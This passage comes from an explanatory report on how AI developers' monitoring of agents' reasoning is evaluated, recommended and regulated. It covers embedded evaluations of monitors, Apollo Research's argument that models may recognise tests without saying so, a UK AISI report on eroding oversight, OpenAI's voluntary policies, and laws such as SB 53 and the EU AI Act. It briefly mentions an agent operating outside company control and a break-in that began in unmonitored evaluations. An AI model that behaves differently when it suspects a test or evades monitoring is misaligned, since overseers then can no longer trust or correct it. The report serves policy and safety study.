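Evaluators also need to know which agents the developer monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company test specific claims about its monitors. These include claims that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that they can themselves be trusted. Coverage matters because an evaluator who read only reasoning from monitored runs wouldn't have discovered the unmonitored evaluations where the July break-in began.

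Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal states as well as its reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. With this access, evaluators can change the states that represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether it behaves differently. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access, but the evidence that models recognise tests supports its argument.

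Evaluators might be able to answer some questions without seeing the model. Redwood Research proposes that companies work with outside evaluators on verified reports of how much step-by-step computation their models can do without writing readable text. The evaluators could interview employees instead of inspecting the models' designs, and employees would have a way to report false statements to them. The reports would cover unreleased prototypes and any other general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Such a report could have helped in the dispute over Astra's recurrent depth, when outsiders had to rely on statements by OpenAI staff.

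### Voluntary recommendations

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. It recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that make oversight possible. Many developers don't measure these properties routinely, so a loss could go unnoticed.

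Taylor's summary of the report lists several further recommendations. Developers should keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that these can serve as an independent check. For instance, if a developer trains an agent to satisfy a monitor that reads its actions, it should not train on the chain of thought, but use it to check whether the training worked. Developers should also keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and store enough logs to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. These recommendations are the research team's own, and the experts may not all agree with them.

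In December, the institute reported that some of the properties it tracks were weakening faster than it had expected. Its primer, published the same day, says that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or a human review. This works only if at least one reader can stop the agent. A researcher who finds the shop agent's remark in a public archive a month later can't do that.

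None of this advice is binding. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that the institute isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, although its work could later inform formal technical standards. The standards that the institute is drafting will also be voluntary. Inc. Russia reports that the institute's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November and planned to publish the drafts within weeks, including one on monitoring.

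OpenAI's commitments are also voluntary. Its rule that automated graders must not see the reasoning is company policy, so OpenAI could change it without breaking a law. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety cases for the training of its leading models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Pachocki and his co-authors call monitorability a "core pillar" of these cases and say that OpenAI has so far relied partly on the chain of thought for this. If the reasoning becomes less informative, OpenAI will need stronger evidence from the models' actions or internal states to make the same case.

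According to Exame, Pachocki has also proposed limiting the progress of AI models until people can supervise them more reliably. This proposal goes much further than any of the recommendations about access.

### Laws that might reach reasoning records

Some laws require companies to monitor AI systems or report on their risks, but these duties only indirectly concern chains of thought. California's SB 53 requires developers of leading models to assess and report catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, according to Help Net Security. A company might use its agents' reasoning as evidence for an assessment, but a duty to report a risk doesn't require it to hand over the records behind the report. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found that companies' public documents don't name anyone responsible for this work.

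The European Union's AI Act has broader rules for high-risk systems. Srikumar and Nguyen note that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively. Gauci explains that providers must also monitor them after release, and collect and analyse data on their performance. These duties are binding, but many are not yet in effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

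Neither account describes a specific duty to keep or publish a chain of thought. A regulator might decide that a bank can't oversee a loan agent effectively without seeing the agent's reasoning, or it might accept a log of the agent's actions. It would have little technical guidance, because NIST found no validated methods or agreed measures for monitoring AI systems in everyday use.
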